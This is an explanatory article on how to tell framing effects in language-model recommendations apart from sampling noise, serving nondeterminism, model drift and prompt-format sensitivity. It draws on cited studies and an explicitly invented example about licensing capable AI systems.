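# Separating framing effects from sampling noise in language model recommendations

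## What does it mean to say that a model recommends something?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. People use such programs for advice about whether to accept a treatment, take a job, pursue a refund or support a law. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently because the same facts are described differently, and researchers now look for framing effects in the advice of language models too. But a model can give two different answers to the same question, so a new answer after a new description may not be caused by the description. Separating framing effects from this variation requires an exact definition of "the model recommends X", which depends on how a model produces text.

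### From tokens to advice

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes how probable each token is as the next one. After "Mary had a little", the example in CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, the most likely continuation is "lamb". Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* describes one round of this process. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoding method picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stop token or a length limit. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more random.

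Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early choice can affect the whole answer. In an invented example, a model writes a paragraph about a proposed law and then a verdict. Half the time the paragraph opens with the benefits, and 90% of those answers end in "adopt". The other half of the time it opens with the costs, and 30% of those answers end in "adopt". The probability of "adopt" is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. In general, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the probability of a recommendation is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that make it. There are too many of those texts to list, but running the model many times and counting the verdicts gives an estimate.

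In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) observed this branching in a hiring decision. They asked a reasoning model, which writes out a long working text before its answer, whether to interview a job candidate. They ran each prompt 100 times and collected yes-or-no answers. On eight prompts chosen because the answers varied, the model answered "yes" 46.3% of the time on average. Because of that selection, this average doesn't show how unsettled models are in general. The researchers then restarted the working text from individual sentences and found, for example, that "no" became more likely once a sentence described the candidate as overqualified.

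### The recommendation distribution

A model's recommendation distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible recommendation in response to one exact prompt under fixed settings. A single answer is one draw from this distribution. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) calls a single response "one realization of a random variable" and estimates the distribution by fixing the prompt and settings, calling the model N times with no memory of earlier calls, and dividing the count for each answer by N.

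In one experiment, researchers asked a Gemini model to name the best music album ever, giving only the band and title. At a temperature of 0.8, 45 of 50 calls returned *The Dark Side of the Moon* and five returned *Abbey Road*. At a temperature of 2.0, the split was 41 to nine. "The model recommends *The Dark Side of the Moon*" is a fair shorthand for either result, but it hides the difference between them, and even at the lower temperature one call in ten returned the other album. Fifty calls can also miss rare answers. An answer with a true probability of 1% would fail to appear in 50 calls about 60% of the time.

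The words "one exact prompt" in the definition matter. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino left the question open and let the model write a ranked list, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* usually came first, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* came around third or fourth. The model's top choice therefore changed between two prompts that a user would take to be the same question.

Counting also needs a rule for deciding which answer a response gives. In a second experiment, the model had to classify a borrower whose debt payments came to 40% of income, which was medium risk under the prompt's rules. In some responses, the model first wrote "High risk", then worked through the calculation and corrected the label to "Medium risk". These responses are all wrong if only the opening label counts, but correct if the whole response does. The same problem arises in policy advice when a model writes something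 like "adopt, but review after two years".

Instead of sampling repeatedly, a tester could ask the model once to estimate what percentage of the time it would pick each option. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) does this for travel destinations because repeated sampling was infeasible at the scale of its experiments. But the stated percentages can change from call to call, and they may not match how often the model would actually pick each option.

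For some prompts, a model gives the same recommendation almost every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training models to give several answers, points out that post-training, which follows the initial stage of learning to predict the next word, often collapses a model's distribution onto one dominant answer. Finding out whether this has happened for a particular prompt requires running it repeatedly.

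### One rule in two descriptions

Testing descriptions against each other goes back to *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying.

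Each student saw one version, so the evidence is the difference between the two groups, 72% against 22%, which no single student's answer could show. Even with this large an effect, two students, one drawn at random from each group, would have made the same choice about 38% of the time (0.72 × 0.22 + 0.28 × 0.78). In a test of a language model, repeated calls take the place of the students, but they show how one model responds to one prompt, not how a population responds.

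The running example, which is invented along with all its figures, adapts the design to policy advice. A legislature is considering a rule that developers of the most capable AI systems must hold a licence before they release one. Analysts expect exactly 100 serious incidents over the next ten years without the rule and 40 with it. In one prompt, the rule "prevents 60 of 100 serious incidents"; in the other, it "lets 40 of 100 happen". Under both prompts, the model chooses one of three recommendations: adopt, reject or uncertain. The facts and the options make up a scenario. The two descriptions are frames, meaning that they state the same facts but stress different sides of them. (Tversky and Kahneman used "frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which the description only partly controls.) The framing effect is the difference between the recommendation distributions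 under the two frames.

Tversky and Kahneman explained their 1981 result by people's tendency to avoid gambles when options are framed as gains and accept them when options are framed as losses. The licensing rule involves no gamble, so a framing effect here would need a different explanation.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran a similar test on real models. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer rights, described each chance of success either directly (such as 60%) or as the chance of not succeeding (40%), and asked for yes, no or uncertain. Across seven models, the recommendation changed with the frame in 32.4% of cases, and 98.1% of those changes were moves into or out of "uncertain". The example includes this third option because a test that looked only for reversals between yes and no would have missed nearly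 all of these changes.

### Why one answer per frame proves little

Suppose that the licensing prompt gets "adopt" with probability 0.6 and "reject" with probability 0.4, and that the frame makes no difference. If a tester asks once under each frame, the two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, since either answer can come first. Nearly half of such testers would see the advice flip and could report a framing effect that doesn't exist. Adding scenarios does not remove the problem, because a tester who collects one answer per frame in ten such scenarios should expect about five flips.

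If the frame has a large effect, lowering the probability of "adopt" by 20 percentage points, from 0.6 under "prevents 60" to 0.4 under "lets 40 happen", the two answers differ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. With no framing effect, they differ with probability 0.48. A single flip is therefore only weak evidence of an effect, and a pair of matching answers is equally weak evidence against one.

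For any number of options, two independent draws from one distribution differ with probability 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each option. If "adopt" keeps its 0.6 and "reject" and "uncertain" get 0.3 and 0.1, the probability rises to 54%. If "adopt" has 0.98 and "reject" the rest, it drops to about 4%, and one answer per frame becomes much better evidence. These figures assume that the calls are independent, which, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino note, outsiders cannot verify for a closed model that they reach over the internet.

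A single pair of answers, one to each frame, can't show how often recommendations differ by chance. The flip rate is the share of compared pairs of answers whose recommendations differ. It can be measured between repeats of one prompt (same-frame disagreement) and between answers to two different frames (cross-frame disagreement), with the first serving as a baseline for the second. Zhang and colleagues measured both on three models and 32 of their scenarios, with three calls per prompt. Repeats of one prompt disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, and answers to different frames disagreed in 34.32%. The gap is strong evidence that chance alone doesn't explain the cross-frame disagreement. The repeats disagreed even though Zhang and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, which should remove the random draw. The serving system can also add variation.

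### Repeat, formatting, wording, frame, facts

A tester can change a prompt in several ways, and the conclusions differ with each.

| What the tester changes | What differs | In the licensing example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat) | Only the call: prompt and settings stay identical | The same question goes to the model again |
| Formatting | Layout: separators, capitals, spacing, requested output format | The options appear as ADOPT, REJECT, UNCERTAIN |
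| Wording | The phrasing; frame and facts stay | "stops 60 of 100 serious incidents" replaces "prevents 60 of 100 serious incidents" |
| Frame | The side of the facts that the description stresses | "lets 40 of 100 happen" |
| Facts | The decision problem itself | "prevents 50 of 100 serious incidents" |

Variation between repeats of the same prompt is sampling noise. Changes in formatting and wording should not affect the advice either, yet they can shift the whole recommendation distribution, and repeating the same prompt will not average out that shift. This complicates any test of framing, because changing the frame also changes the words. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) distinguishes general prompt sensitivity, which is instability, from a framing effect, which pushes answers in a particular direction. In its arithmetic comparisons, adding the word "more" to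 the prompt raised the rate of wrong "more" answers in most models, and adding "less" likewise raised the rate of wrong "less" answers.

Deciding whether two frames state the same facts takes judgement. "Lets 40 of 100 happen" is arithmetically the complement of "prevents 60 of 100", but "lets" also suggests that the rule is to blame for the 40. "40 of 100 still happen" would be more neutral. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators check all 240 scenarios for such evaluative cues, and revised the ones that failed. Anyone testing the licensing example would have to decide whether this suggestion of blame is part of the frame under study or a flaw in it.

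A change of facts is a separate case, because new facts can justify new advice. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino added the sentence "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon" to their album question, that album fell from 90% of answers to none at the same temperature, which is what a user would want. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that medical guidance should vary with a patient's age, other illnesses or pregnancy, but that equivalent inputs on matters of safety or compliance should get the same output. New facts are harder to separate from framing in policy questions. If a prompt mentions that the reader runs a small AI company, that may be an irrelevant detail, or it may indicate whose costs the model should weigh.

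### Advice without an answer key

A tester can check whether a model's sum or line of code is right, but nobody has an answer key for the licensing rule. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives two reasons why answer keys for decisions are hard to get. Asking experts what they would choose in each case is expensive, and the result depends on which experts are asked. Waiting for the outcome doesn't settle the question either, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A legislature that adopted the rule and then saw 70 incidents might still have decided well given what it knew. The tester is left with checking whether the model's choices are consistent with one another.

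*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for errors by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since it can't win without doing so. A violation proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which one. This argument assumes that a true answer exists even if nobody knows it, and there may be no such answer for a policy choice that rests on values. In that case, a framing effect shows only that the model's advice changed with the description of the policy. This is still a problem for an adviser, because the description is not a reason for or against the policy.

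A model's recommendations can also be stable across frames without being stable across repeats. If a model returns "adopt" and "reject" half the time each under both frames, its framing effect is zero, but its recommendation on any one run is still random. Fluri and colleagues remark that a model that often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be trusted where the stakes are high.

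Advice can be stable in both senses and still be bad. A model that answered "reject" to every licensing proposal, whatever its merits, would have a flip rate of zero. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. A small model never solved 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks, yet its actions were about as consistent on those tasks as on the ones it sometimes solved, so it could be consistent by repeating a plan that failed. Zhang and colleagues treat consistency and correctness as separate properties, and note that some variation may be justified when a question leaves out preferences that the answer depends on. The licensing prompt is such a question, because it gives the number of incidents but not the cost of the rule.

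## Why does a model answer the same question differently each time?

The best-known cause is the random sampling of each token, which users can partly control through the temperature setting. The serving system adds variation even when sampling is turned off, and a provider can change the model between calls.

### Temperature and top-p

Before the draw, the software turns the model's scores for the candidate tokens into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

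p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. When only two tokens are likely, their probabilities depend on the gap between their scores divided by T.

Suppose the licensing prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the model gives "adopt" a score of 2.0 and "reject" a score of 1.6, and every other token has a negligible probability. Temperature changes the probabilities but not these scores. At temperature 1, the gap of 0.4 gives "adopt" a probability of 60%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles the gap to 0.8 and raises the probability to 69%. At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the token with the highest score, here "adopt".

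Many services also offer a setting called top-p. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from those. If "adopt" has 0.6, "reject" 0.3 and "uncertain" 0.1, a top-p of 0.8 keeps "adopt" and "reject", rescales them to 67% and 33%, and makes "uncertain" impossible. That could ruin a framing test, since nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues found were to or from "uncertain".

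### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

Even with the random draw removed, the same prompt can produce different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

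Queens is part of New York City, so this split changed the text without changing the fact. The number of distinct texts is therefore a poor guide to how often a recommendation would change.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1230 + 4 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind.

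The order of addition depends on what else the server is doing. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the programs on its graphics processors (GPUs) split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours. That difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem.

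According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same outputs, but a single user can't see or control the other requests. When the lab switched to programs that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The lab argued against the popular explanation that the parallel processors inside a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

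A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it processes that prompt alone and always picks the highest-scoring token. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt with a batch size of one and greedy decoding on an Nvidia H100 GPU. They tried three ways of running the model and got two distinct outputs in four runs, three in three, and two in three. In one case, a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the text. The repeats became identical once they disabled one routine for computing attention (the step that relates each token to the earlier ones) and a reduced-precision number format. A few runs of one prompt can't show how common such differences are.

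Qi and colleagues also measured the effect of ordinary batching on a larger scale, changing the other requests in the batch between repeats. Only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same text. On 188 queries that asked a model to call a software function, the call changed for only two. The comparison is loose, since the two tests used different prompts, and a request for a function call usually has a clear right answer, while a policy question may not. Still, it suggests that the text changes far more often than the model's decision.

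Making a model's answers reproducible slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab's own test job took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use slower programs and its output rate fell by 56%. The method of Qi and colleagues adds only 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time on one widely used serving system, because it fixes the shape of the computation and leaves the standard programs in place. Testers who run an open model can choose to accept the slowdown, but those who call a commercial model over the internet can't change how the server runs.

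### Contested answers move the most

Serving noise doesn't affect every answer equally. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities instead of finished texts. They ran four open models on four types of GPU, 50 times per configuration, while other questions shared the batch. For about 90% of the tokens they tracked, the probability moved by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and for roughly 1% it moved by as much as 5%. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved most.

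Fu and colleagues found that the scores shift by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the softmax formula turns similar shifts in score into different shifts in probability. If the gap between two scores shifts by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while a probability of 1% becomes only 1.1%. Contested recommendations, where two options each have a substantial chance, are therefore more sensitive to these shifts. A change of a few percentage points is small compared with a framing effect of 20 points, but it could easily be mistaken for a framing effect of three.

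The variation grew with batch size and was almost the same on all four types of GPU, but different GPUs can still produce different text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of GPU with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different text on at least one type of GPU.

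Cooper and colleagues also found that the two leading candidates had scores within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of the 2.6 million tokens they checked. If those two candidates hold nearly all the probability, a gap of 0.1 is a split of about 52.5 to 47.5. At a rate of 1%, a 500-token answer would contain about five places where a small rounding error could change the text.

### The case for and against testing at temperature zero

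Temperature zero has advantages for a tester. It removes the random draw, usually the larger source of variation, so a few repeats show how much variation the serving system adds. Cooper and colleagues point out that finance, healthcare and law need to replay a model's exact response for auditing. If an organisation runs its adviser at temperature zero, a test at that setting also matches what its users will get.

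Greedy decoding hides how close the decision was. If "adopt" has a probability of 51% and "reject" 49%, greedy decoding returns "adopt" every time (serving noise aside), and the answers look unanimous. A slight rewording that moves the split to 49 against 51 then reverses every answer. Greedy decoding can also hide a large framing effect, which is just as serious, because a frame can move the probabilities a long way without changing which option leads. The invented figures below are for one-word verdicts on the licensing rule.

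| Chance of "adopt" at temperature 1, "prevents 60" | Chance of "adopt" at temperature 1, "lets 40 happen" | Difference at temperature 1 | Difference at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 2 points | 100 points |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 points |
| 95% | 55% | 40 points | 0 points |

At temperature zero, the largest framing effect in the table does not show up, while the smallest looks like a complete change in the recommendation. This happens because greedy decoding shows only whether the most likely option changed, not how far the distribution of recommendations moved.

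When a model writes an argument before its verdict, greedy decoding can return the less likely recommendation. Suppose that 52% of answers to the licensing prompt open with the benefits, and 60% of those end in "adopt". The other 48% open with the costs, and only 10% of those end in "adopt". Greedy decoding produces an answer that opens with the benefits and ends in "adopt", but over many calls at temperature 1, the model recommends adoption only 36% of the time (0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.1).

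Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, offer some evidence that low temperature hides a model's uncertainty. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), and called a model "sure" of a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was sure of 79% of questions at 0.3 and 50% at 1.0. But 73% of its sure answers were right at 0.3, against 86% at 1.0. The share of all questions on which it was sure but wrong fell from 22% to 7%, so many of the wrong answers it gave consistently at low temperature varied at the higher one.

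The pattern was much weaker in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B answered 98% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3 and 94% at 1.0, but at 1.0 it gave consistent wrong answers to 16% of questions. Consistency at a high temperature is therefore better evidence than consistency at a low one that a model strongly favors one answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

On balance, a framing test should use the temperature that users will get, and add temperature zero when the question is whether the leading option changes. Reproducibility is a weak reason to prefer zero because, on a server with deterministic arithmetic, a tester can sample at temperature 1, record the random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw), and replay every answer later. Qi and colleagues note that seeded sampling works with their method if each request carries its own random-number state.

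### Early choices in reasoning models

The longer a model's working text, the more a small difference can grow. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most requests had close to zero matching tokens before the next one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, but reasoning models also generate each token based on all the tokens before it.

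If each token has a small, independent chance f of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − f)^L. If f is one in 1,000, that is about 10% for a 100-token answer and over 99% for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often texts would diverge, and their predictions were typically within about a factor of 1.5 of the measured rates. They also cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens when the hardware or batch size changed. Random draws at a temperature above zero make texts diverge far sooner than rounding does.

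Different chains of thought can still lead to the same recommendation, but the recommendation can change if an early choice, such as which drawback to discuss first, pulls the argument toward one option. With Macar and colleagues' hiring prompts, for example, a sentence about overqualification made "no" more likely.

This also limits Fu and colleagues' proposal to estimate a model's exposure to serving noise from the token probabilities of a single run. Those probabilities come close to the recommendation distribution for a one-word verdict, but not after a chain of reasoning. In the first section's invented example, a single run would show a 90% or a 30% chance of "adopt", depending on its opening. The true figure is 60%, and estimating it requires repeated runs from the start.

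### Models that refuse or ignore the temperature setting

Much of the advice about temperature assumes that users can set it, but many recent models no longer allow this. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 does not accept temperature and top-p together. By April 2026, Opus 4.7 returned an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps a fixed number of top tokens), according to Anthropic's migration guide as cited in a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

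A request to set the temperature to zero can fail silently when it goes through an intermediary. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports sampling settings such as temperature and that they "will be ignored". It gives the same notice for Opus 4.7. A tester who sets the temperature to zero there gets answers drawn at the default setting, with no error message, and may report their variation as serving noise.

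OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to a table that users compiled in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. For example, a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set gpt-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 and got an error stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. The table lists GPT-5.2 as an exception because it accepts temperature and top-p when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none". A later thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more reasoning models now do the same. These are users' findings, and the rules change between releases.

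Turning reasoning off to control temperature changes what is being tested, because a model that answers immediately may have a different distribution of recommendations than it does after long reasoning. A tester who needs the reasoning version therefore has to accept the default temperature and measure the variation by repeating the prompt. If a service accepts a temperature setting without returning an error, the tester can easily check whether it has any effect by repeatedly sending a prompt that gets evenly split answers, at temperature 0 and at 1. If the answers vary equally at both temperatures, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

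### Model drift

Even with every setting fixed, a model's recommendation distribution can change over time because the provider changed something. This is called model drift, and a tester who compares answers from different days can mistake it for noise or, worse, for a framing effect.

Answers can change because a model name starts to refer to a different model. In OpenAI's developer guide, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that routes requests to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If a provider points such an alias at a newer model, the tester gets answers from a different system without changing any code. Providers may also substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues on how to detect such swaps from outside.

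The software around the model can also change. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. It then began passing the setting on, so an identical request could have produced a different amount of reasoning on June 21 than on June 23.

Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's prompt template normally inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight sent the model a different prompt without anyone editing it. In tests spread over two days, this caused up to 37.60% of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs, where the outputs would otherwise have matched. Because this change can be mistaken for hardware noise, the researchers fixed the date in all their reported runs.

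Extra repeats don't correct for drift if the tester finishes one frame before starting the other. Suppose a tester runs the "prevents 60" prompt on Monday and gets "adopt" in 60% of calls. The provider updates the model on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the "lets 40 happen" prompt gets "adopt" in 45%. The 15-point gap may come entirely from the update. A thousand more calls on each day would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show whether the update or the framing caused it.

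Alternating the two prompts call by call solves most of this, because an update, a change of date or a busy hour on the server then affects both frames about equally. The tester can also send one unchanged control prompt repeatedly at the start and end of the test. If the distribution of recommendations for that prompt shifts by more than sampling noise would explain, the model or the conditions it runs under have changed, and the answers from before and after the change should not be averaged together.

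## How much do formatting and wording move a model's answers?

Repeating the same prompt can't show whether a different separator or synonym would have shifted all the answers. Researchers have studied this mainly with exam-style questions, because they can count a model's correct answers under each version of the prompt. They disagree about how large the effect is, and much of the disagreement is about how software marks the answers.

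### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, treated prompt layout as a set of separate choices. The format "Passage: (text) || Answer:", for example, has two labels, a colon after each, and two bars between the fields. They kept the words and varied everything else, replacing a colon with a dash or a line break, "Passage" with "PASSAGE", and options A and B with I and II. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew ten formats at random for each, and put one or five worked examples before every question.

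One study measured the spread for each task, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several versions of the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon, and the largest was 76, on LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) did not remove the spread. A search over 320 formats on GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

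The spread is a harsh measure because it compares the best and worst formats. It also grows with the number of formats. Going from ten to 20 would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Chance would produce some spread even if no format were better than another. If a model had an independent 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right under each of ten formats, the best and worst formats would still differ by about five points on average. In practice, a model gets many of the same questions right under different formats, so chance contributes less than that. It could account for part of a 7.5-point median spread, but not for a gap of 76 points.

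The effects of a format also carried over poorly from one model to another. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats and found that the one that did worse on one model also did worse on a second in 56% to 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on only 61% of pairs. A tester who finds a neutral layout for the licensing prompt on one model therefore can't assume that it is neutral on another.

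### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a wider range of changes. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways, in four groups: damage to words (typos, missing small words, stray spaces, split or merged words), padding at both ends of the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. To check that the damaged questions were still answerable, they had another model judge 2,400 of them, and it found five that had lost necessary information.

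The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Typos | Quotation marks at both ends | Added persona | Paraphrase with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
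| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | −7.1 | −10.5 | −5.3 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | −14.8 | +1.8 |

Typos hurt every model, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than a framing test would contain. Paraphrases, the closest match to a change of wording, did little harm except to GPT-5. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's loss is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the effect differed so much between benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrases by a language model may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

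Although average accuracy shifted only slightly, a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question, P the version of the prompt and R the run. The total variance of Y splits into three parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

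The first term is item difficulty, meaning that some questions are harder than others. The second is prompt sensitivity, the variation between versions of one question. The third is sampling noise.

Suppose a model gets one question right under every version of the prompt and another right under half of them. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' average scores, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625, which is the part due to item difficulty. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125, so two-thirds of the total seems to come from the prompt.

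By this method, Romanou and colleagues attributed roughly half of the variance to the prompt in most open models, and more than about 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they ran each version of each question only once. The model in the example might ignore the wording of the second question and guess, and be right half the time. The table of right and wrong answers would look the same, and the calculation would still attribute two-thirds of the variance to the prompt.

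The researchers assume that variation between runs is negligible, and say their figure for the prompt is therefore an upper bound. The assumption is more plausible for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero, than for GPT-5, since OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow a temperature setting. Sampling noise is less of a problem for the accuracy losses in the table, because it affects the original and altered prompts alike and largely averages out over thousands of questions. Estimating all three parts requires several runs per prompt, and the later section on sources of variation sets out a model for doing so.

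### Does the marking exaggerate the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of reply, but not the questions themselves. Where possible, they marked the replies both with a fixed rule and with a second language model that compared each reply with the correct answer.

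For multiple-choice questions, the rule picked the answer option that the model gave the highest probability, instead of using a written reply. One template asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability that it starts with "A" or "B" is a poor guide to which option it would have chosen.

Accuracy varied much less across templates with a model as the judge than with the rule. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rule gave the open model Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

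The language model judge was not essential. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule could recognize equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either the rule or the judge. Three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's. Agreement was weakest on questions about stories, where correct answers can take many forms.

Sclar and colleagues' data support part of this argument. They found a median spread of 7.5 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options. When they instead checked whether the model's text began with the right answer, the median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because models often gave no valid option. In one task, the model had to name the type of stereotype in a passage. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4%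 to 83% when they compared probabilities. When they checked the text, accuracy was 61% with the colons and 33% without them.

Some of Brittlebench's largest losses may have the same cause. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks at both ends cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Most questions have four or five options, so random guessing would get over 20%. A score that far below chance suggests that the software often failed to find a valid answer, not that the quotation marks changed which options the model chose.

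However, Hua and colleagues' results are consistent with a good deal of instability, because average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. If a new template turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers have changed. Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the 50 hand-marked questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 73% across all six benchmarks.

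One differing result among the 12 breaks this kind of agreement, so the flip rate between two GPQA prompts would be lower than 48%. With one answer per template, some of the changes may also come from serving noise, even with greedy decoding. However, these figures don't include switches from one wrong option to another.

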